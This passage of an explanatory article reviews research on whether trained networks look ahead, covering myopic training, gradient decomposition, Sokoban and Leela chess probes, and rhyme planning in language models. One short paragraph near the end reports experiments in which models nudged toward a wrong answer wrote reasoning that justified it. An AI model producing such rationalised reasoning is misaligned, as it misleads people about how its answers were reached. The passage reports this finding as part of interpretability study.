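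In words, if we hold the earlier positions fixed, no other weights would give better predictions at the current position, summed over the text. Such a network may leave breadcrumbs, but this criterion doesn't reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to such weights if the loss meets certain conditions, including strong convexity (roughly, the loss forms a single bowl). A real transformer's loss isn't convex, so the proof makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

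The myopia gap is the loss after myopic training minus the loss after ordinary training. A large gap means good predictions on this kind of data depend on pre-caching.

### Where pre-caching is necessary, and where it hardly matters

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which preparation should pay. At each position $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. If the switch is off, the network has to output $x_n$. If it is on, the right output is

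$$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is therefore of no use at position $n$, but the network may need it at any of the next ten positions. If the network computes each sine as the number arrives, it only has to add up ten stored values later, instead of computing all ten sines at once.

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers both ways. The table gives the transformers' losses, divided by $p$ to adjust for how rarely the switch is on, and the chance that the network never needs a given sine.

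| $p$ | Chance that a sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic networks learned very little. In the ordinary networks, linear probes could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from the hidden state after the first layer. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship. Even at $p=0.01$, where about nine in ten of the sines are never used, ordinary training produced networks that compute them in advance.

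English text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The average loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, which means the typical probability given to the right token fell from about 3.8% to 3.3%. A network that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network got about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text from breadcrumbs alone.

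A small gap shows that a network can do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular network might still pre-cache a lot. To check this, Wu and colleagues froze the ordinary network and trained a second one that could read the frozen network's hidden states for the earlier text. The second network didn't have to prepare anything for later tokens, so it could use all its computation to predict the next one. It reached 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary network. So preparing for later tokens made the ordinary network only slightly worse at predicting the next one.

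On longer passages from books, the myopic network predicted the first few tokens better than the ordinarily trained network. It then fell behind as the preceding text grew longer, presumably because its earlier hidden states contained less that it could use. We would expect this if ordinary training produces some pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million weights upwards, the myopia gap grew with model size. However, they started with models that had already been through ordinary training, then trained them further with either the ordinary or the myopic method. Some pre-caching may have survived the myopic training, which would make the gap too small, or the switch to myopic training may have disrupted the larger models more, which would make it too large. The passages were again only 64 tokens long,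 so the test could not reward preparation for the end of a page. The leading models are now far larger and read far longer texts, so we can infer little about them from the small gap in GPT-2.

### A third source: shared weights

The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs leaves out an effect of using the same weights everywhere. Suppose another line in the text mentions "a course in Lisbon Portuguese", where looking up the language at "Lisbon" helps to predict the next word. The network also uses the weights trained to do this at "Lisbon" in the sentence about Maria. It therefore looks up the language early in that sentence, even if no later error there ever affected what it computes at "Lisbon".

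Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient accordingly. They pick one hidden state, at position $i$ and layer $k$, and divide the gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part of the gradient runs through that hidden state to the prediction of the next token, and the pre-cached part runs through it to later predictions. The shared part is everything that bypasses the hidden state. It can still change how the network computes that state because all positions use the same weights. Calculating the split requires computing the gradient twice, once normally and once with the path through that hidden state blocked. The difference is the part that went through it.

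Rofin and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on a small task called Conditioned Majority. The network reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then has to produce a token that most often came right after "A". It helps to note at each position whether the previous token was "A", even though this doesn't help predict the next random token. Networks got the first answer right 99% of the time after ordinary training, but 76% after myopic training. In an easier version, where the network only has to find the most common token, myopic training still gave 100%, because one round of attention at the end can do the counting.

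They also studied OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from records of random games. It receives only the moves, but probes can partly reconstruct the board from its hidden states. A square matters for the next prediction if changing the colour of its disc would change which moves are legal. Squares that don't matter yet may matter later in the game.

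To find out why the network represents both sorts of square, Rofin and colleagues trained it, fitted the probes, and then repeated the training with the same starting weights and order of games. At each step of the repeat, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the hidden states toward what the finished network would represent. The table shows 95% intervals for each part's total. A positive number means that the part helped build the representation.

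| Part of the gradient | Squares that matter for the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't matter yet, the direct part made no clear contribution, pre-caching contributed a little, and the shared weights seem to have contributed the most. These numbers come from one small network and the board's sixteen central squares, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

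The results for language are harder to reconcile. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories and got losses of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the one for GPT-2, a much larger model, whereas the Pythia results suggest that smaller models should have smaller gaps. One possible reason is that myopic training is slower and these models trained for only 1,000 steps. Most grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, came mainly from the direct part of the gradient. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

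### When a useful feature is a by-product

A free-floating rationale has to explain why a design exists or persists. If the network looks up Portuguese in the sentence about Maria only because of the line about the language course, the lookup's later benefit to the Maria sentence doesn't explain why it happens at that point. The lookup is then like the dark feet that spread along with the broken-wing display. Training produced it there, but not for that use.

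Something similar happened in the easier majority task. While the network was still reading random tokens, it already tracked the most common one so far, although this couldn't help it predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues found that the shared part of the gradient was mainly responsible for this tracking. The shared part was no longer the main cause from the tenth token on, where the network needs the count for its next prediction.

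The future may still have played a role in such a feature. The shared part includes everything that bypasses the chosen hidden state, so it may contain pressure from later errors on other positions. Even if the feature is a breadcrumb, the later position reads it because doing so lowers the loss there. But we can no longer claim that training put the feature at the earlier position in order to help later.

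This weakens one argument for crediting training with a network's foresight. Anyone who says that training prepared the network for what was coming has to show that later errors shaped the relevant computation, and they may not have shaped breadcrumbs and shared features. The case for crediting the network isn't weakened in the same way, because it doesn't depend on which part of the gradient built the mechanism.

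But pre-caching alone doesn't give the network foresight either. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is computed from a number the network has just read, and it doesn't represent a later event. A network that stores it resembles the young squirrel, which buries a nut without picturing winter. A large myopia gap is therefore evidence of preparation, but not necessarily of look-ahead.

Rofin and colleagues found signs in Gemma 2, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights, that a feature's influence on later predictions can differ from its usefulness for decoding later tokens. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the model's prediction of the next token with the effect on its predictions of the tokens after it. They also trained a simple linear map that used the hidden state to predict tokens up to five places further on. The features that mainly affected later predictions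 contributed less to this map than the features that mainly affected the next one.

They take this as strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning. It does count against the idea that look-ahead is mostly pre-caching. But a feature that helps with the next token could also be part of a plan, as when the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. The linear map also measures only what can be read from the hidden state, and only a few tokens ahead. The measurements on Gemma 2 come from the finished model, so they don't directly show what shaped its features during training.

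### Trial and error in Sokoban

In trial-and-error training, unlike training on recorded text, the network's choices affect what comes next, so training can reward a choice for its later effects.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC network, a type that carries memory from step to step, to play Sokoban on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. These repeated passes give it time to compute, but its designers didn't specify what it should compute, and they included neither a model of the game's rules nor a search program.

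The network received −0.01 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the puzzle. Training aimed to raise the sum of the rewards $r$ that follow a move, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + 0.97\,r_{t+1} + 0.97^2\,r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The final reward of 10 counts as about 5.4 if it is 20 steps away and about 0.5 if it is 100 steps away. Pushing a box into a corner brings no more immediate penalty than any other step, but it forfeits the final reward. Over many games, training makes such pushes less likely. After 250 million steps of play, the network solved 97.3% of new puzzles from the same collection.

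Most of this learning again relies on hindsight, because the weights change only after the network has pushed the box, the game has continued, and the rewards have arrived. Errors also propagate back through the network's memory for up to 20 steps, so a later result can change what the network learns to compute and store at earlier steps. This corresponds to the off-diagonal terms in a language model.

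But the training also includes a forecast of how much reward is still to come, made by a part of the same network called the critic. Training makes a move more likely if things go better than the critic estimated, and less likely if they go worse. A game can last for well over 100 steps, but training processes it in stretches of 20. At the end of each stretch, it uses the critic's estimate in place of the later rewards.

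So the training does represent the future, but only as a single number. A low estimate may indicate that a position is hopeless, but it doesn't identify which push ruined it or what the player should have done. The network being trained produces this estimate itself, since the critic and the part that chooses moves share the same layers, so it would be odd to say that training had foresight the network lacked.

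### Learning from a program that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero's training contains much more look-ahead. Leela is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both combine a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the position on the board and follows possible lines of play, one after another. For each new position the search reaches, the network supplies a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the search visits moves more often when the network gives them higher probabilities or when they lead to better estimates. The program then plays the move with the most visits.

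The visits also serve as training targets. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the loss for AlphaGo Zero, a related program for the game of Go:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{T}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $v$ is the network's estimate of the result and $z$ is the actual result, which is known only after the game. The last term keeps the weights small. The middle term compares the network's move probabilities, $p$, with each move's share of the search visits, $\pi$. If the search makes 420 of its 600 visits to one move, 120 to a second and 60 to a third, the targets are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A network that gives these moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a loss of about 1.39 on this term. If it matches the targets exactly, the loss falls to 0.80, the lowest possible value for these targets.

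*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that AlphaZero uses search when it plays, so its new games are slightly better than the ones its network has already trained on. Training on the new games improves the network, which then guides a better search, and the loop repeats.

The Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead learned outside such a loop. They report that it learned by supervised training on the results of searches that an earlier model had guided. The training target was much the same, but the look-ahead that produced it came from a different network and a search program that people had written.

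In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained later Leela networks in a similar way, using stored games from a teacher program that searched 600 positions per move. In early experiments, the new network was almost equally strong whether the teacher used the same network design or an older one. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the teacher's strength matters far more than its network design. This fits the idea that a teacher mainly passes on the quality of its choices.

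### Reasons for moves and reasons for looking ahead

In Leela's case, the reason for a particular move was often represented during training. If a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate two moves later, the search can reach the checkmate, score it as a win and visit the sacrifice more often. This is look-ahead in the full sense, and it happened before the student network's weights changed. The case for crediting the training with foresight is therefore much stronger for Leela than for a network trained on recorded text.

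However, the student never receives the lines of play that the search explored. It receives only each move's share of visits, which it has to match in a single run without a search program. It could do this by working out some of the later moves internally or by relying on patterns on the present board, and as in the counters game, the loss depends only on the result. The search therefore represented why the sacrifice was good but not why a network would do well to look ahead for itself, so the second reason was free-floating as far as the training set-up goes.

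Sandmann and colleagues provide evidence that the network doesn't automatically acquire the search's reasons for a move. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the right move is the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. When they ran the search used in Leela's training on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. Such positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the search would have given the network the right target.

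In Sokoban, people represented the goal when they set the rewards, and they chose the game partly because it is hard to play without planning. The critic represented how promising a position was. But neither the people nor the critic represented why one push was better than another in each puzzle, and nothing in the training represented a reason to build a planning mechanism. If the network plans, the reason training produced that mechanism was also free-floating, although someone may have hoped for the result.

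A network pre-caches a result because storing it lowers a later loss, and nobody needs to have thought of that reason. But people wrote much of the recorded text that networks train on, and many of them knew how their sentences would end. A poet may choose the end of one line with the rhyme in the next line already in mind. A network that learns to anticipate the rhyme is predicting the choices of someone who had a reason for them. The training program compares tokens and changes weights without representing that reason, so any foresight it passes on here was originally the poet's.

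The separation is even sharper in the counters game, where a network trained on the backward-induction program's list receives only the moves, not the reasons for them. If researchers later found that the network searches through possible continuations, it couldn't have copied that method from the list.

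## What trained networks compute at the moment of choice

The search machine in the counters game represents the reason for its move and acts on it, while the table machine outputs the move that the reason supports without representing the reason. Researchers have used probes and interventions to try to determine which of the two some trained networks resemble.

### Future moves inside Leela

The Leela policy network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and keeps a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares. The score for a move depends only on the final hidden states of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves on the squares those moves involve.

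The researchers needed positions in which looking ahead helps and the best line is already recorded. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a best continuation. They dropped the puzzles that a weaker version of the chess network Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also dropped the ones that Leela itself got wrong, because a network that misses the best line probably doesn't represent it. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

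In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. Many of the remaining puzzles involve a similar sacrifice. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection.

When Jenner and colleagues replaced the layer 10 activity at the third move's landing square with activity from an altered board, the log odds of the right first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter, for obvious reasons. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. So whether Leela moves the knight to g6 depends heavily on what the network has stored about h4, which the rook hasn't reached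 yet.

They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Attention head 12 in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. Setting only the weight that links those two landing squares to zero lowered the first move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would take a move from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

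Other heads mostly connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece making that move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect. A rule of thumb about the present board can't easily explain this, because the first move seems to depend on what a piece could do from a square where it doesn't yet stand.

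Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It takes the first move's landing square, $t_1$, and gives every square $y$ a probability of being the third move's landing square, $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{T}U^{T}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state on a square, the probe learns the weight matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

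The 92% figure applies to hard puzzles that have one best line and that Leela already solves. It doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, where several continuations may be equally good and the current position may be enough to choose a move. Jenner and colleagues make no claim about such positions, and even among their puzzles the effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares.

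### Further ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, probed the same network for the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth, counting the present one. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves. They did poorly on the seventh move, but still better than on a random network. Cruz takes this to be close to the limit of how far ahead the network can look.

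The effect of patching depended on which moves landed on the same square. Cruz labelled each puzzle by its sequence of landing squares, so 112 means that the opponent captures a piece where it has just landed and the player then moves to a different square. In 11223 puzzles, the opponent makes two such captures before the fifth move lands on a new square. Patching the network's activity at that square strongly affected its choice of first move. In 11233 puzzles, the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, and patching there had hardly any effect.

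The head that Jenner and colleagues found seems to respond to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether this pattern covers moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This suggests that the network has one mechanism it can apply at different distances, rather than a separate mechanism for each. But the head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a different head in the same layer is more active in other lines. Cruz can't say whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

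A network that recognises patterns of capture is also looking ahead if it uses them to compute which move will come fifth and the result changes its first move. The evidence doesn't support the idea that the network plays through the game one move at a time, because in such a search the opponent's reply would be as important as the player's own next move. Probes can recover some information about the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, from Leela's activity. But neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that altering activity on the squares where those moves land has an effect comparable to altering it on the squares of the player's own moves, unless one of the player's moves lands there too. The reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, as Jenner and colleagues suggest, or the network may use the information in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

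### When look-ahead loses out

Look-ahead may affect a choice without deciding it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela finds the right move at an intermediate layer and then drops it. To see these intermediate choices, they removed what the later layers add and fed the rest into the part of the network that scores moves. They call these puzzles "forgotten" and wanted to know whether look-ahead had failed in them or had worked but been overridden.

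They repeated the chess experiments above on these puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. A probe could read that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solves. In one position with checkmate in two, setting the single attention weight to zero cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the network was still using look-ahead to support the right move, but not strongly enough to choose it.

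In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chooses a quiet move instead. The same network can also estimate who will win, so Sandmann and colleagues gave it the position after the right move and the position after Leela's choice. It rated the first higher in 97.0% of the puzzles. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked ahead after the last round of attention, and only the final step of the last layer displaced it.

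Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. Using the scoring rules of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, they measured how much each layer's choices would improve the safety of the player's own king or increase the threats against the opponent. The later layers tended to favour safety. They then shifted the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

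This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but weaker evidence that caution only hides solutions the network has already found. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 it had solved before. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before the change. Sacrifices are common in chess puzzles, so a push towards aggressive play may help even where the network never had the solution.

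The last layer does much more good than harm. In a tournament between moves chosen by different layers, the second-to-last layer was rated 1670 and the complete network 2268. Its caution also has a good reason, because giving away a piece usually loses. But these experiments give no evidence that the network computes that reason when it plays a quiet move. The caution may be closer to the squirrel's digging, and in these puzzles it overrides a reason that the network does represent.

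### Routes in Sokoban

Unlike Leela, the Sokoban network runs through its layers several times before each move. Bush and colleagues count this as planning only if the network forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them.

Probes were trained to read two things for every square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The answers depend on what the network goes on to do, so nobody can check them until the game is over. Each probe has just 160 weights, and its only input is the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for one square. The probes did far better than others that were given the board instead of the network's activity.

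The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop as the network ran. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at once. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet. If there are three options at every step and the solution takes ten steps, searching from one end can mean checking $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. Two searches of five steps each need only $2 \times 3^5 = 486$. The network doesn't appear to list sequences in this way, so it resembles bidirectional search only in its general approach.

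In some puzzles the network began with a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target. This looks like evaluation, but the evidence for it consists of selected examples and is much weaker than the evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them.

Bush and colleagues also gave the network extra time by keeping the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which allowed 15 more runs through its layers. The probes' predictions of the rest of the game improved steadily. We wouldn't expect this from a network that only retrieves stored answers. They also examined the network after every million steps of early training. Versions with more accurate plans tended to solve more additional puzzles when given extra time.

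To test whether the routes represented in the network guide its moves, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with a move along that route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the player's own route and 200 to test the route of a box. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size to the network's activity instead.

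| Layer altered | Player's route, probe's vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their results varied a lot, so some of the successes may come from disturbing the network in any way. A more serious worry is that the change may only have made the network avoid certain squares, since Bush and colleagues repeated part of it at every step. But in the examples they show, the probes detected a new route across the board after the change, including squares where they had not intervened, so the network seems to have worked out the rest of the route itself.

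In these levels, a push is good because it leads the box along a route to a target, and the network represents that route and acts on it. The network therefore represents the rationale for the push, even though nothing in the training did.

### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sentence rarely has one right continuation, which makes look-ahead harder to test in language models. Rhyme makes it easier to test because it restricts a word that the model has yet to reach. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. They used a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce part of a model's computation with units that are easier to interpret. Each unit, called a feature, ideally represents one thing.

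The model's first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it could continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" leads to an animal. When they inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model still ended the line with that word.

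Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that when Lindsey and colleagues inserted a word in this way, it worked in 70% of 25 poems, and only at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The model may have composed the other half differently, or the transcoder may have missed the features. Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the company doesn't release the model's weights.

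### Rhymes in 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which the model creates information about a later word, from backward planning, in which it uses that information to choose the words that lead up to it. Forward planning alone could be just pre-caching, as when a model stores the rhyme sound and uses it only when the line is about to end. Backward planning is look-ahead, because information about the later word affects the choice of the present one.

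They used ten groups of rhyming words. For each pair of groups they tested, they took the model's average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme with group 1, $\bar h_1$, and the average for group 2, $\bar h_2$. The difference gives a steering vector:

$$s_{1\to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar h_2 - \bar h_1)$$

They added this vector to the hidden state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line. After a first line that ended in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a vector for words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one.

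To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word without steering. The rest of the second line was the only information it had about the rhyme. All 23 models produced a word from the right rhyme group more often than chance. They recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as well as they recovered the rhyme of ordinary lines.

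Something similar happened when the models answered questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an", even though the noun came after the article.

These results show that the rhyme affects earlier words in the line. It is less clear that the model represents a particular later word when it chooses those earlier words. Lines that end in "light" or "night" probably contain "golden" more often than lines that end in "sing", so a model could learn to write "golden" after an "-ight" line without representing "light".

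### Forward without backward

Planning looks much weaker in Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They argue that reading a later word from a model's activity is a poor test of planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many of its later tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan. They add that an intervention alone can also mislead. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and may fail to write "Austin" if researchers remove that information, but it would write "is" next in either case. They therefore count a model as planning only if the represented word also shapes the words before it.

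Hanna and Ameisen tested this in the Qwen-3 family with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest of the five they analyzed, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Using transcoders, they found features for "accountant" at the point where the model chose between "a" and "an". When they removed such features, the models did worse on words that need "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the models did much better.

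A planning feature like the one for "accountant" seems to raise the score for "an" mostly through further features, such as ones that promote "an", rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed, the effects were much weaker than when the others could change too. Here the model represents the later word and uses it to choose the present one, though it looks only a word or so ahead.

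In couplets the same models mostly planned forward only. Near the end of the second line, they retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first and used it to choose the last word. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original sound and boosted those for a new one. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. But when they kept the steering on and had the model finish either the original line or the one it had written under steering, the new rhyme was equally likely after both, so the steered line had done little to prepare for it.

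Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models and found backward planning in all of them, so the two results seem to conflict. Differences between the tests may explain part of this. Maar and colleagues switched the steering off before the model filled in the last word, and they counted any rate above chance as a positive result. Hanna and Ameisen left it on, and strong steering towards the new rhyme could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. They did find some short-range preparation in the larger models, such as a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". Both results are consistent with the planned rhyme having a weak influence on the earlier words, perhaps mostly on the last few.

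### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes and interventions in the same models, which had up to 70 billion weights. They used probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before that word. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than one based only on word frequency. In couplets, the probe did much better, and for the largest model in each of the three families, it also did clearly better at the line break than one token later.

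Ma and Rui then took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on one line, pasted in a hidden state from the other, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other word. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, differed from the rest. In its early layers, pasting at the last word changed the rhyme, while pasting at the line break had no effect. Around layer 30 this reversed, and by layer 33 pasting at the line break produced the other rhyme 63% of the time.

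Five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, about nine-tenths of the full effect of 63%. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. These numbers are rough because they come from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the 95% interval for the full effect runs from 48% to 78%. But a second method, which used steering vectors and more data, led to the same conclusion.

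In every other model they tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, pasting at the line break had almost no effect. Pasting at the last word did change the rhyme, though it often had little effect in the smallest models. So the probe could read the rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B, but the model got it from the word "fright". The line break may contain the information only because attention passively copied it there.

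These results bear on whether a model represents the future when it rhymes. "Ends in -ight" describes both the line the model has read and the line it will write. A model that goes back to "fright" each time it produces a rhyme can use a fact about the past, much as the rule machine uses the present pile without computing the next one. In that case, changing the hidden state at "fright" is almost the same as changing the prompt. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models, but as evidence of a stored plan it has the same weakness.

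Gemma-3-27B isn't the only model that can be steered at the line break. Maar and colleagues also did this with Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In two smaller models, Jacopin found that changes at the line break had no effect. They worked only at the final token of a prompt that left out just the rhyme word, where inserting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost nothing to 46%. The rhyme is the next word at that point, so we can learn little about look-ahead from this result.

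Even in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui can't rule out that the information at the line break matters only when someone pastes it in. They also counted only the final rhymes, so their experiment shows where the model gets its rhyme, but not whether the rhyme shapes the words between the line break and the rhyme.

### Plans that a model writes out

The strongest language models of 2026 are much larger than any of these, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the hidden activity. Once a model has written "end the next line with rabbit", every later token can draw on that plan, so the model needs less look-ahead within a single run.

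Reading such a plan doesn't show that the model uses it, and neither does a successful probe. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They take this as a sign of implicit planning, because the answer seems to have shaped the reasoning that was supposed to produce it. But the nudge came earlier in the prompt, like the word "fright" in the couplet, so the reasoning could depend on the suggestion the model had read rather than on a representation of the answer it was going to give.

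### Present, used or compared

To choose between two plans, a system has to do more than follow one of them to its end. Cruz looked for signs of this in Leela, using 609 chess puzzles where it gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves, A and B. Patching the square where B's third move lands often made A more likely, and patching the square for A's third move often made B more likely. So later moves on both lines affect Leela's choice.

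This does not show that the network compares the lines. The probabilities of all legal moves have to add up to 1, so lowering B's score automatically makes A more likely. Leela could score each line separately and combine the scores only when it converts them to probabilities. This might still count as comparison in a modest sense, since a simple search also scores its options and picks the best. But nobody has found a step at which Leela uses the outcome of one line to evaluate the other.

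Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for unused alternatives in small language models that they had trained to find paths through a network of numbered points. Each problem had two correct paths and a false one, with no intermediate points in common. They compressed the model's activity before its answer into a code $A$, and each path into a code $B$, then measured the mutual information between them:

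$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The information two codes share is zero if knowing one tells us nothing about the other. When a model trained in the usual way solved a short problem, its activity shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it didn't take as with the false path. On longer problems the ratio fell to 1.45. The models keep some information about a second solution, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change that information to see whether it affects the answer.

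The table sorts the main cases by what the experiments establish.

| Case | Is the later information present? | Does the choice depend on it? | Does the network compare alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B (Ma and Rui) | Yes | Almost no effect | Not tested |
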